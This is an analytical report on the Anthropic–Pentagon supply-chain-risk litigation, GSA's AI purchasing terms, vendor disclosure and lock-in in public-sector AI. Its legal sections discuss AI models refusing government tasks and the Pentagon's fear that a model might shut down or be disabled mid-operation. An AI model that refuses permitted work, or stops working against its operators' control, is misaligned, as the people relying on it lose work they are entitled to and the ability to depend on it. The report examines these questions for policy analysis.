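Customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the measures, and law firms told clients to reconsider their dealings with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. On 5 March, Amodei tried to calm customers by saying that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them. A month later, the D.C. Circuit quoted the remark as a reason to doubt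 how much harm the company faced.

Lin blocked the wider measures in her final judgment. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to issue his order, and she found that five agencies had taken only interim steps that Anthropic could not challenge under one of its claims. The 2018 exclusion, which is limited to work for the Pentagon, survives.

### Whether an open refusal can be a supply chain risk

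Katsas and Rao relied on dictionary definitions to interpret the 2018 statute. Under those definitions, to manipulate a product is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a function is to decline to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sets out this reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes the majority as asking "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

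Under the majority's reading, training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulating the product, and each refusal counts as denying the user a function, even if Anthropic has published its reasons in full.

Some of the text supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of an unwanted function, and it would hardly have needed the word if every item already required malice. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers usually read a general phrase in that position as covering more things of the same kind.

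In her dissent, Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a similar case from the records of Congress, which he thinks the majority neglected in favour of a dictionary.

Her objection to the consequences is harder to answer than her argument from history. If the majority is right, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A mapping program also enforces a restriction when it locks out the 501st user of a 500-user licence, as does OpenAI's safety stack when it blocks a lawful request.

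The majority would presumably reply that the secretary must still find an exclusion necessary and the alternatives inadequate. Those requirements protect suppliers only if judges examine the findings closely, and the D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon was due more deference on national security. The Pentagon's handling of alternatives under the 2010 statute is not encouraging. Lin found that Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable, with no sign that anyone had considered them. His letters to congressional committees left out the discussion that the law requires.

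#### The case for distrusting the next version

Besides definitions, the majority relied on Claude's past refusals of government tasks and on the dispute over its use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether it could depend on the model. According to Reuters, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

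The operation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The parties in Lin's court did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. An officer could still wonder whether the company would object to the next operation.

The argument about future versions is better. Anthropic trains its models on broad values as well as specific refusals, so neither side can list everything a new version might decline to do. Lin responded that the Pentagon decides when to install each version and had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a problem. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers told her that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them the way it checks hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.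 They were surely right that no set of tests covers every situation in a war.

But that is equally true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. A developer that has refused one term may refuse another, and might train its next model accordingly.

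In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on this ground. He wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, after filing a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that judges must be able to review national security claims. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a less obvious reason to treat an open refusal as equivalent to tampering.

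### Punishment for a refusal or for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but does not require it to sign a contract on the company's terms. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Lin, by contrast, found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public.

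Lin first asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's measures, and she had plenty of evidence that it was. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and Trump had called it "radical left". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions since 2024, had given the company a Top Secret clearance in that time, and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

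She also relied on officials' conduct before and after the designation, which in her view did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

Some of these points are stronger than others. A military can badly need a product and distrust its maker, and that combination would worry a general. The government might reasonably use Mythos to find flaws in software while refusing to use Claude in combat. Michael's email is more damaging to the government's case. He told Anthropic they were close to a deal two days after describing it as an unacceptable threat to national security. If signing a deal could remove the threat, the Pentagon was not worried about hidden sabotage.

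The same inference also supports the D.C. Circuit's view. If a signature would have resolved everything, the problem was the lack of one. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view too, because it made the designation conditional on the contract term two days before Amodei published his refusal. But Lin noted that Amodei had already been making his case in the press, so both explanations remain possible.

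The scope of the punishment helps to distinguish retaliation from a response to the refused contract term. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, and perhaps why it barred contractors from using Claude on its work. It cannot explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why an aircraft manufacturer should have to replace payroll software that uses it. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strongest for the measures that the D.C. Circuit did not have to review.

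But the majority's explanation is still too simple. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon's reasons in the D.C. Circuit case came largely from Michael's memo, which Lin had also read. In it, Michael described a "potentially manageable" negotiation that became an unacceptable threat over several steps, including Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its conduct in the press. This suggests that the publicity mattered to him.

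#### Whether the hearing could wait

The two courts also disagreed about timing. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. Lin held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before excluding it. She cited the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August decision in a case about Hesai Technology. That decision required the Pentagon to give a company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for haste.

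The 2018 statute lets the government delay notice in urgent cases, and Hegseth invoked that exception. But his timetable makes the urgency hard to believe. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently thought it could run the model safely for months, and Anthropic could have answered a notice in a week. In the meantime, the Pentagon could have held off on new installations without designating Anthropic.

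A hearing would also have caught Michael's mistaken warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. He gave the warning in his memo and repeated it to Lin on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic's engineers could have explained before the designation that the company has no access to a model running on Pentagon systems, but Anthropic saw the government's reasoning only after it had sued. The Pentagon's regulations under the 2010 statute call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who had not been bargaining with Anthropic, but Michael wrote the assessment himself.

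### What a refusal now costs

Since 2026, a supplier that rejects a term from the Pentagon risks losing its other defence business as well as the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

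The threat of designation can affect a supplier even if it thinks designation is unlikely. Suppose a supplier would lose a $100 million contract by refusing a term, and sees a one-in-four chance of a designation that would cost it another $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then $350 million. The additional $250 million can help the Pentagon get terms that the supplier would refuse if only the contract were at stake, without designating a second company. In its petition, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

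CCIA makes the same complaint on behalf of the industry, arguing that the D.C. Circuit turned a defence against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing. CCIA is a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral. Its description of the 2018 statute as a shield against malicious foreign actors also assumes the answer to the question that divided the judges. But its practical worry does not depend on that reading. Even a supplier that has read the statute and avoids sabotage cannot know in advance which of its licence terms an official will find unreasonable.

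Some suppliers could withstand exclusion better than others. In April, the D.C. Circuit cited evidence that the dispute had won Anthropic customers, including Amodei's remark to staff that the company's app had reached second place in the app store. Anthropic could also afford to litigate in two courts for most of a year. A small company that sells targeting software to defence contractors has no public following to bring it new customers, and it might run out of money before a judge considered its case.

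The power to exclude a supplier can also discourage companies from speaking publicly. A source in the contracting industry said in April that companies feared losing work over their past decisions and public positions, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. When Lin ruled in August, the head of another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed the end of the uncertainty, but the D.C. Circuit revived it four weeks later.

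The Pentagon could lose from this too, if developers decide that its business is not worth the risk. So far, none has visibly done so. By July, long after the designation, eight companies had deals to put their technology on classified networks, and the money and clearances are still attractive. The threat seems to have discouraged suppliers from refusing terms more than from selling. However, a company's decision not to bid would go unnoticed, and a company that does bid can raise its price to cover the risk or keep its best engineers on commercial work.

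The Pentagon had other ways to deal with the danger it described. In June, according to Constantin, Trump issued a memo that barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. That rule addresses sudden changes by any developer, including one that has no dispute with the Pentagon. In May, Michael said the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. A buyer with several working suppliers has less to fear from one company's refusal and less reason to punish that company as a warning to others.

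The most serious harm may be that developers become less willing to tell the Pentagon how their models fail. In January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin that punishing the company would discourage those who best understand how the technology can go wrong from discussing it. A developer whose tests show that its model misidentifies targets would want the Pentagon to know, but its lawyers might now advise it to consider whether the warning could be cited against it in a risk memo.

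## Buying AI for civilian public services

Civilian agencies rarely have reason to disagree with a developer over weapons or surveillance. A benefits office, for example, wants a model to summarise claims, draft letters and explain the rules to caseworkers. It worries about wrong answers, leaked personal data and new versions that behave differently, and it usually has fewer technical staff than the Pentagon to deal with these problems.

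### From market research to renewal

A US federal agency buying AI normally starts with market research. Its staff describe the task, find out which products could do it, and ask suppliers about security and price. Many agencies then place an order through the General Services Administration's (GSA) Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose basic terms GSA has already negotiated. Others buy through a reseller or a cloud company's online marketplace.

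Before the model handles real case files, the agency needs a hosting environment that meets federal security standards. If the use could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the Office of Management and Budget also requires the agency to write an impact assessment. Someone then has to watch how the model performs. When the order ends, the agency renews it, invites competing offers or stops using the model.

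When an agency writes the order, it settles much of who is responsible for errors, sometimes without realising it. If the order requires only "access to an AI assistant", the supplier has delivered as soon as the assistant responds, regardless of the quality of the response. The agency can enforce a standard of accuracy if the order sets one, such as getting 95% of a set of test questions right, including after every update. Rules on data mostly come from standard clauses, chiefly one that GSA wrote in 2026. Whether the supplier must give notice of updates depends partly on that clause and partly on what the agency requested.

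### OneGov and the one-dollar deals

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates a single offer from a supplier to the whole federal government. In August 2025 it agreed nominal prices with three developers. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) lists the dates of these agreements.

| Developer | Introductory price | Expired | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
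| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40% off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026 | A further extension |

Token Runner treats Anthropic's $1 price as covering a whole agency, while *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as the price per user. An agency of 50,000 people would pay $1 by the first account and $50,000 by the second, though even the larger sum is tiny for a year's use of a frontier model.

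For these prices, agencies got ready-made products for their staff, such as Claude for Government. An agency that wants its own case-management software to send requests to a model needs programming access, which developers normally sell separately. They charge for it by the token, a chunk of text usually a bit shorter than a word. The introductory prices also didn't cover the agency's own work, such as cleaning up records, training staff and checking the model's answers.

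The first renewal came in September. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI had moved from a flat fee to charging by consumption. The new deal has no minimum order or access fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). State and local governments can use it too. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two will review progress after a year.

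Anthropic followed in October with a similar deal (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Eight months earlier, GSA had cut off access to Claude on its USAi platform on the president's orders. Google extended its offer again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Metered pricing can greatly increase what an agency spends on AI. If 5,000 staff each used two million tokens a month at a list price of $5 per million, the full bill would be $50,000 a month. With a 50% discount, the agency would pay $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, for something that cost it a dollar the year before. The bill also grows as staff find more uses for the model, while the agency's budget is usually fixed for the year.

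The value of a percentage discount depends on the list price, which the developer sets. OpenAI's agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections", which normally mean that no comparable customer gets a better price. These protections do not prevent the developer from raising the price for everyone.

GSA credits OneGov's AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings for about 3.5 million federal employees, Will reported. That works out at $400 per employee. Token Runner points out that GSA calculated the savings itself, against list prices, and that nobody has audited them. Many agencies would never have bought licences for all their staff at list price, so the real saving is surely smaller. The low prices were still a good deal for an agency that used the year to find out whether the tools helped, but less so for one that rebuilt its work around them without asking what the second year would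 cost.

### Two drafts of one clause

GSA also wrote standard terms for buying AI, in clause 552.239-7001. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June. The table draws on the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), and on comparisons of the two drafts by Pullin and colleagues and by Crowell & Moring.

| | March draft | June draft |
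|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities bought through GSA's Schedule | Any GSA contract under which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use |
| Licence to the government | Irrevocable, for "any lawful Government purpose" | Irrevocable, but only for the work in the order and the product's commercial features |
| Refusals by the model | Forbidden if they rest on a supplier's "discretionary policies" | No ban |
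| Foreign components | Forbidden | "Maximize" the use of models under US control; incidental foreign parts allowed if they bring no security or foreign-control risk |
| Duties by supply-chain role | The contractor answers for every "service provider" | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to comply | The contractor must "ensure" compliance |
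| Liability | Reasonable costs of removing the system after termination for breach of the "unbiased AI" duty, with no cap | The same costs, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and up to a cap |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

The March licence closely resembled the any-lawful-use term that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. GSA said its ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have left in place any refusals trained into the model.

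By June, GSA, the government's main civilian buyer, had dropped both terms. One was the any-lawful-use term, which the Pentagon had excluded a company for refusing a little over three months earlier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version that GSA adopted in the autumn and mentions no return of either term. The two buyers face different risks, which may partly explain why their approaches differ. A refusal in combat could lead to deaths, while a caseworker whose assistant refuses a question can usually look up the answer. GSA also needs many companies to accept the same standard terms, so it has more to lose from terms that drive them away.

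The June draft also gave suppliers more time to disclose every AI system they used. In March, GSA had proposed a deadline of 30 days after contract award. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, the June draft allowed 120 days from the start of work unless the contract set another date. An agency that did not set one could go four months without a formal record of which AI systems its contractor was using.

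Both drafts had strong protections for data. The government would own what its staff typed into the model and what came out. Suppliers could not use either to train or improve their models, or to guide their marketing. They would have to keep government data apart from other customers' data, restrict their own employees' access to it and delete it when the contract ended. They would also have to report any incident affecting the data within 72 hours.

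### The "unbiased AI" rules

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order that bars agencies from buying language models that don't follow "unbiased AI principles". These roughly require a model to be truthful and not slant its answers towards an ideology. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December, and GSA turned the principles into contract requirements.

GSA made these duties stricter in June. It removed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of a dogma, but also removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have had to guarantee the result. It listed ways a supplier might introduce bias, including the choice of training data and a system's standing instructions. Many contractors control only the instructions. A company that resells another firm's model would have been making a promise about training that it had no part in and could not inspect.

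Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised the Pentagon's contracts, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that the requirement was "unworkable" both technically and contractually. A contract can require a model to answer within two seconds because both parties can measure the time, but nobody has an agreed test of whether a summary of the research on minimum wages is neutral. A model may also give a balanced answer to one wording of a question and a lopsided answer to the next.

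The phrase is mostly gone from the version GSA adopted. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when staff ask it for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Contractors must still hand over documents and test methods connected with the principles if the government asks, and the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content".

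Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not object to testing for bias but did not know what "ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, considered the clause much less open to abuse than before but thought an official might still use the vaguer wording to "force the hand" of a vendor.

Their worry is reasonable, because GSA kept the power to suspend a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem. An official who dislikes a model's answers on climate change could now suspend it without ever saying what would count as a fix. But an agency needs a quick way to stop a model that is giving people wrong information, and it would be odd to make the agency prove a breach first.

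### How far industry shaped the clause, and whether it is final

Suppliers got much of what they asked for. After they objected to the March draft, GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and dropped its licence, its ban on refusals and its ban on foreign parts. In comments on the June draft, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

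GSA then removed the definitions of the four supply-chain roles and applied the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. It also relaxed the foreign-control rules for "fully open" models, whose makers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. This concession is small because the makers of most so-called open models publish only the weights.

GSA has a practical reason to listen to the companies that sell through its contracts. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) begins by noting that the Coalition's members account for a significant share of those sales.

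People outside industry also influenced the clause. GSA adopted a definition of sensitive usage data that closely follows a test Tillipman proposed at a public hearing in July. The definition covers records that show how the government works, even when no single record would reveal anything on its own. Civil-liberties groups, like the companies, had attacked the "unbiased AI" wording. Industry also did not get everything it wanted, since Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause altogether. In its first redraft, GSA made big concessions on ownership, sourcing and secrecy but toughened the duty that came from the president's order, so companies apparently found it easier to change GSA's own ideas than the White House's.

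GSA announced the final text of the clause on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is not yet a formal regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in a 6 November update.

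Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is supposed to follow, but GSA has set no dates. Until then, GSA can rescind the clause on its own. Contractors that have signed the clause must still obey it, and a supplier's click-through terms cannot override it. But agencies cannot count on having the same protections in next year's contracts.

### What suppliers disclose when a buyer asks

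A right to documents helps only if the documents are informative. The best evidence comes from American cities and counties. In 2023, state and local officials formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for managing AI. The coalition wrote an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers. The questions cover what a system is for, what data its makers trained it on, how well it performs and who oversees it.

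Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale, from little or no relevant information to substantive disclosure, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but even there only 16 of the 39 earned the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those named or described a measure of quality. Others gave a figure with no way to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal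 testing".

That last answer is almost useless to a buyer who doesn't know which questions the vendor tested. A score of 90% is poor for easy questions about office opening hours but might be impressive for disputed housing claims, though one claimant in ten would still get a wrong answer. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so no agency could compare two products or repeat a test.

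The interviews help explain the gaps. Many vendors saw the form as advertising, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to read what they wrote. Some did not know the answers. A company that builds a permit assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 cannot describe training data that OpenAI never showed it.

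Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better for starting a conversation than for judging quality. Their advice is sensible, and one official described a vendor that gave fuller answers once it trusted that the questions were not a trap. But a conversation takes staff time and some expertise, which small cities lack. One public official in the study asked only "how does it solve the problem?" and did not want any of the technical detail.

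Their sample is limited because all the forms came through one coalition and most of the vendors they interviewed had fewer than 50 employees. Frontier developers publish far longer reports on their models' abilities, but those reports seldom cover a particular agency's rules, and the small company that sells the finished product often has to answer the agency's questions itself.

Federal buyers are in a better position in one respect, because GSA's drafts let contractors submit documents in confidence, which should reduce their fear of competitors seeing them. But confidentiality does not help if the contractor is a reseller that never had the information. An agency would probably learn more from running 200 of its own past cases through the product than from any form.

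### British councils and their suppliers

British local authorities have few suppliers to choose from when buying AI, and few specialists to advise them. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025. It focuses particularly on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have legal duties to each child.

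Several interviewees complained about the market. One said that a few specialist companies supply most council software, add their own AI to it and charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because a supplier might take a long time to make a requested change or might never make it. In the wider market, according to a figure Lyu and colleagues cite from another source, Microsoft has won more than £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the second-largest supplier, Palantir.

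That figure supports the general complaint, but public bodies also buy a great deal of ordinary office software from Microsoft, so its contract total may be a poor guide to AI spending in particular. The figure also doesn't cover the specialist firms the interviewees complained about. A council could have several chatbots to choose from and still depend on the one company that runs its social-care records.

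Technical skills are also scarce. About 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital work, data or technology, compared with 6% across the British public sector. Meanwhile, employees have started using AI tools on their own. One interviewee counted more than a thousand people a month using ChatGPT on a council's network, and others described colleagues pasting confidential case notes into public chatbots. Because the council never bought the service, no purchasing clause protects that data.

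Interviewees also described what Lyu and colleagues call a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for an AI system often lack the power or knowledge to do anything about it. In one near miss, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got back something "completely different". If she had not read it before using it, the person she was assessing might have received the wrong care plan.

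Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such errors are, and Lyu and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative. Still, the only safeguard that worked in the near miss was a careful reader. The council could not have relied on the supplier to catch the mistake, because the supplier had no reason to know what the assessment should have said.

### A benefits office after an update

Caseworkers at a hypothetical federal office that pays disability benefits use an AI assistant to check each claimant's savings against a legal limit. The claimant's car does not count toward the limit. A contractor sells the assistant under a $2 million order, a cloud company hosts it, and a frontier developer makes the model. After the developer's new version of the model replaces the old one, the assistant starts counting the car in 5% of cases.

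#### Who must notice

Nobody clearly has a duty to look for this fault. Under the final clause, the contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially degrades the model's performance or truthfulness. In both drafts, the seven days started when the contractor identified the change, and a contractor that never tests the savings rule will not find the fault. The developer tested the new version on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and it scored better than the old one.

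The office is therefore the most likely to find the fault, if it has prepared a test. If it kept 200 claims it had already decided and ran them through every new version, about ten would come out wrong on the first morning. Without such a test, it would have to wait for a caseworker to notice the fault or for appeals to pile up.

It would help agencies to have the old and new versions of a model running together for a while. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide a major new version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one. An agency can write the same condition into its own order, preferably as a firm requirement.

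#### Who must tell whom

The office has no test to catch the error, and a caseworker spots it after six weeks. She tells her manager, who tells the contracting officer, the official with authority over the order. The contracting officer can suspend the assistant that afternoon. He also writes to the contractor, which asks the developer what changed.

The developer may have no duty to answer the office. The final clause binds subcontractors that handle government data, and a developer whose model runs on another company's servers might never handle any. GSA's June draft had separate duties for developers and would probably have covered this one. GSA spared developers a burden by basing obligations on who handles the data, but it may also have left out the company that knows most about the update. The contractor has to rely on its own commercial agreement with the developer.

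The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours if it materially violates the clause. But the contractor can argue that it has not violated the clause, because it promised reasonable efforts at accuracy and chose a well-regarded model. The 72-hour rule for data incidents does not apply either, because no data leaked. The office has to tell the claimants, because it made the decisions and must reopen them.

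#### Who pays

In six weeks, the assistant checked 3,000 claims and got 150 wrong. Caseworkers corrected 50 of these without realising that the errors had a common cause, and the office wrongly refused the other 100. After two months of delay, it has to pay those claimants $900 a month each, or $180,000 in total, which it would have owed anyway. The additional cost is $90,000 to review all 3,000 claims, at half an hour per claim and $60 an hour.

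The office will probably bear that cost itself. Under standard federal terms for commercial purchases, an agency can demand that a supplier redo defective work, but the supplier normally doesn't have to pay for the wider consequences of a defect. Work is defective only if it falls short of the order. An office that wrote a 95% accuracy requirement into its order, with a price reduction for missing it, could at least make a claim, but the contractor could reply that 95% of the answers were right. A better requirement would have tested the savings rule separately.

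If the office terminates the order because the contractor breached it, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the assistant, up to a quarter of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. This does not cover the cost of correcting the decisions. If the office keeps the assistant and waits for a corrected version, the contractor owes nothing under that provision. Whether the contractor can recover anything from the developer depends on a contract that the office has probably never seen. The claimants get their back payments, but GSA's clause does not compensate anyone who fell behind on rent in the meantime.

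## How dependence on a few suppliers arises

After six weeks of wrong answers, the benefits office might want an assistant built on another developer's model. To get one, it would have to pass a new security review, rewrite instructions tailored to the old model, reconnect its case records and retrain its caseworkers. The money and staff time this takes are its switching cost. Lock-in occurs when that cost keeps a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

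### When switching pays

Switching saves an agency money only if this condition holds:

yearly saving per user × number of users × number of years > switching cost

Suppose an agency has 10,000 users, plans three years ahead and would have to spend $12 million to switch suppliers. That comes to $400 per user per year, so its current supplier can charge up to $400 more per user per year than an equally good rival before switching would save the agency money. If the supplier charged $350 more, for example, the agency would overpay by $10.5 million over three years, but it would still stay because switching would cost $12 million.

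Some of the cost of switching suppliers is the same however many people use the system. A $2 million security review, spread over three years, costs about $67 per user per year for an agency with 10,000 users, but $1,333 for an agency with 500. This makes small agencies easier to lock in.

How long a rival's advantage lasts matters a great deal for frontier models, because developers overtake one another every few months. If the agency expects the advantage to last only six months, it would have to be worth $2,400 per user per year to justify switching. A supplier could therefore fall behind several times without it ever making sense for an agency to leave. The cost of switching may also explain why developers offered federal agencies a first year for a dollar or less, since a model becomes more expensive to replace once staff have built their work around it.

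In a frequently cited case, the US government spent $112 million more on Microsoft Office for the Department of Agriculture than it would have spent on Google Workspace, to avoid "perceived costs to switch", according to the trade group NetChoice (2023). Under the condition above, this made sense only if switching would have cost more than $112 million, or about $1,120 for each of the department's roughly 100,000 employees. But an agency that overestimates its switching costs can pay such a premium needlessly, and it will not discover the mistake if it never switches.

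Some accounts also attribute the $112 million figure to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. An auditor's finding would be much more credible than one from NetChoice, which was campaigning for more competition in government software and has Google as a member. Unless a document from the auditor confirms the sum, it is safer to treat it as an advocate's estimate. A price comparison also doesn't show whether the cheaper product would have met all the department's needs.

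### What ties agencies to one supplier

Few companies can build a frontier model, and one of them sometimes has an ability the others lack. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies clamouring for new AI tools in June while the White House, which had tried to ban Anthropic's products, gave them no guidance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expected rivals to release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). If he was right, each spell of dependence on one developer would be short. But even two months may be too long for an agency that wants to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do.

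Eight months after four developers received equal Pentagon awards in July 2025, Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* had praised the four awards as a way to avoid lock-in "from the outset". The other three companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but SecurityWeek reported that some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. Michael said in May that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he could not easily turn on a few other models, according to Defense One (2026).

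Staff habits also make it harder to switch suppliers. People learn how to phrase requests for one model and where it tends to go wrong, and they build templates and small programs around it. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to test everything again.

Suppliers can deepen this dependence by being helpful. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon, while its rivals had been less aggressive in supplying forward-deployed engineers. These engineers work inside the customer's organisation and adapt the product to its needs. They make the product more useful, but they also do work that the customer's own staff would have learned from. Once they leave, the agency may have nobody who knows why the system is set up as it is or what replacing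 it would cost.

An agency can also depend on one model through several products without noticing. Palantir builds Claude into its platforms, Microsoft into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon into Bedrock, a service for renting models (Goodwin and Salem, 2026, *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*). An agency that buys all three might believe it has three AI suppliers, yet a fault in one version of Claude could affect all three products. The danger is smaller when a product offers several models, as Bedrock does, because the agency may be able to change the model and keep the product.

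Goodwin and Salem, who work on administrative law at the Center for Progressive Reform, are also concerned about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nobody can reliably identify software written with it, and they think checking every component a program relies on would be effectively impossible. This is a serious obstacle to banning everything made with Anthropic's tools. It is less of a problem for an agency that only wants to stop depending on Anthropic, because finished software keeps running even if Anthropic is no longer a supplier.

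### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

An Anthropic executive alarmed Michael in January 2026 by asking about the use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Ma, Michael told a podcast that he went to Hegseth and that the Pentagon's leadership then realised it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

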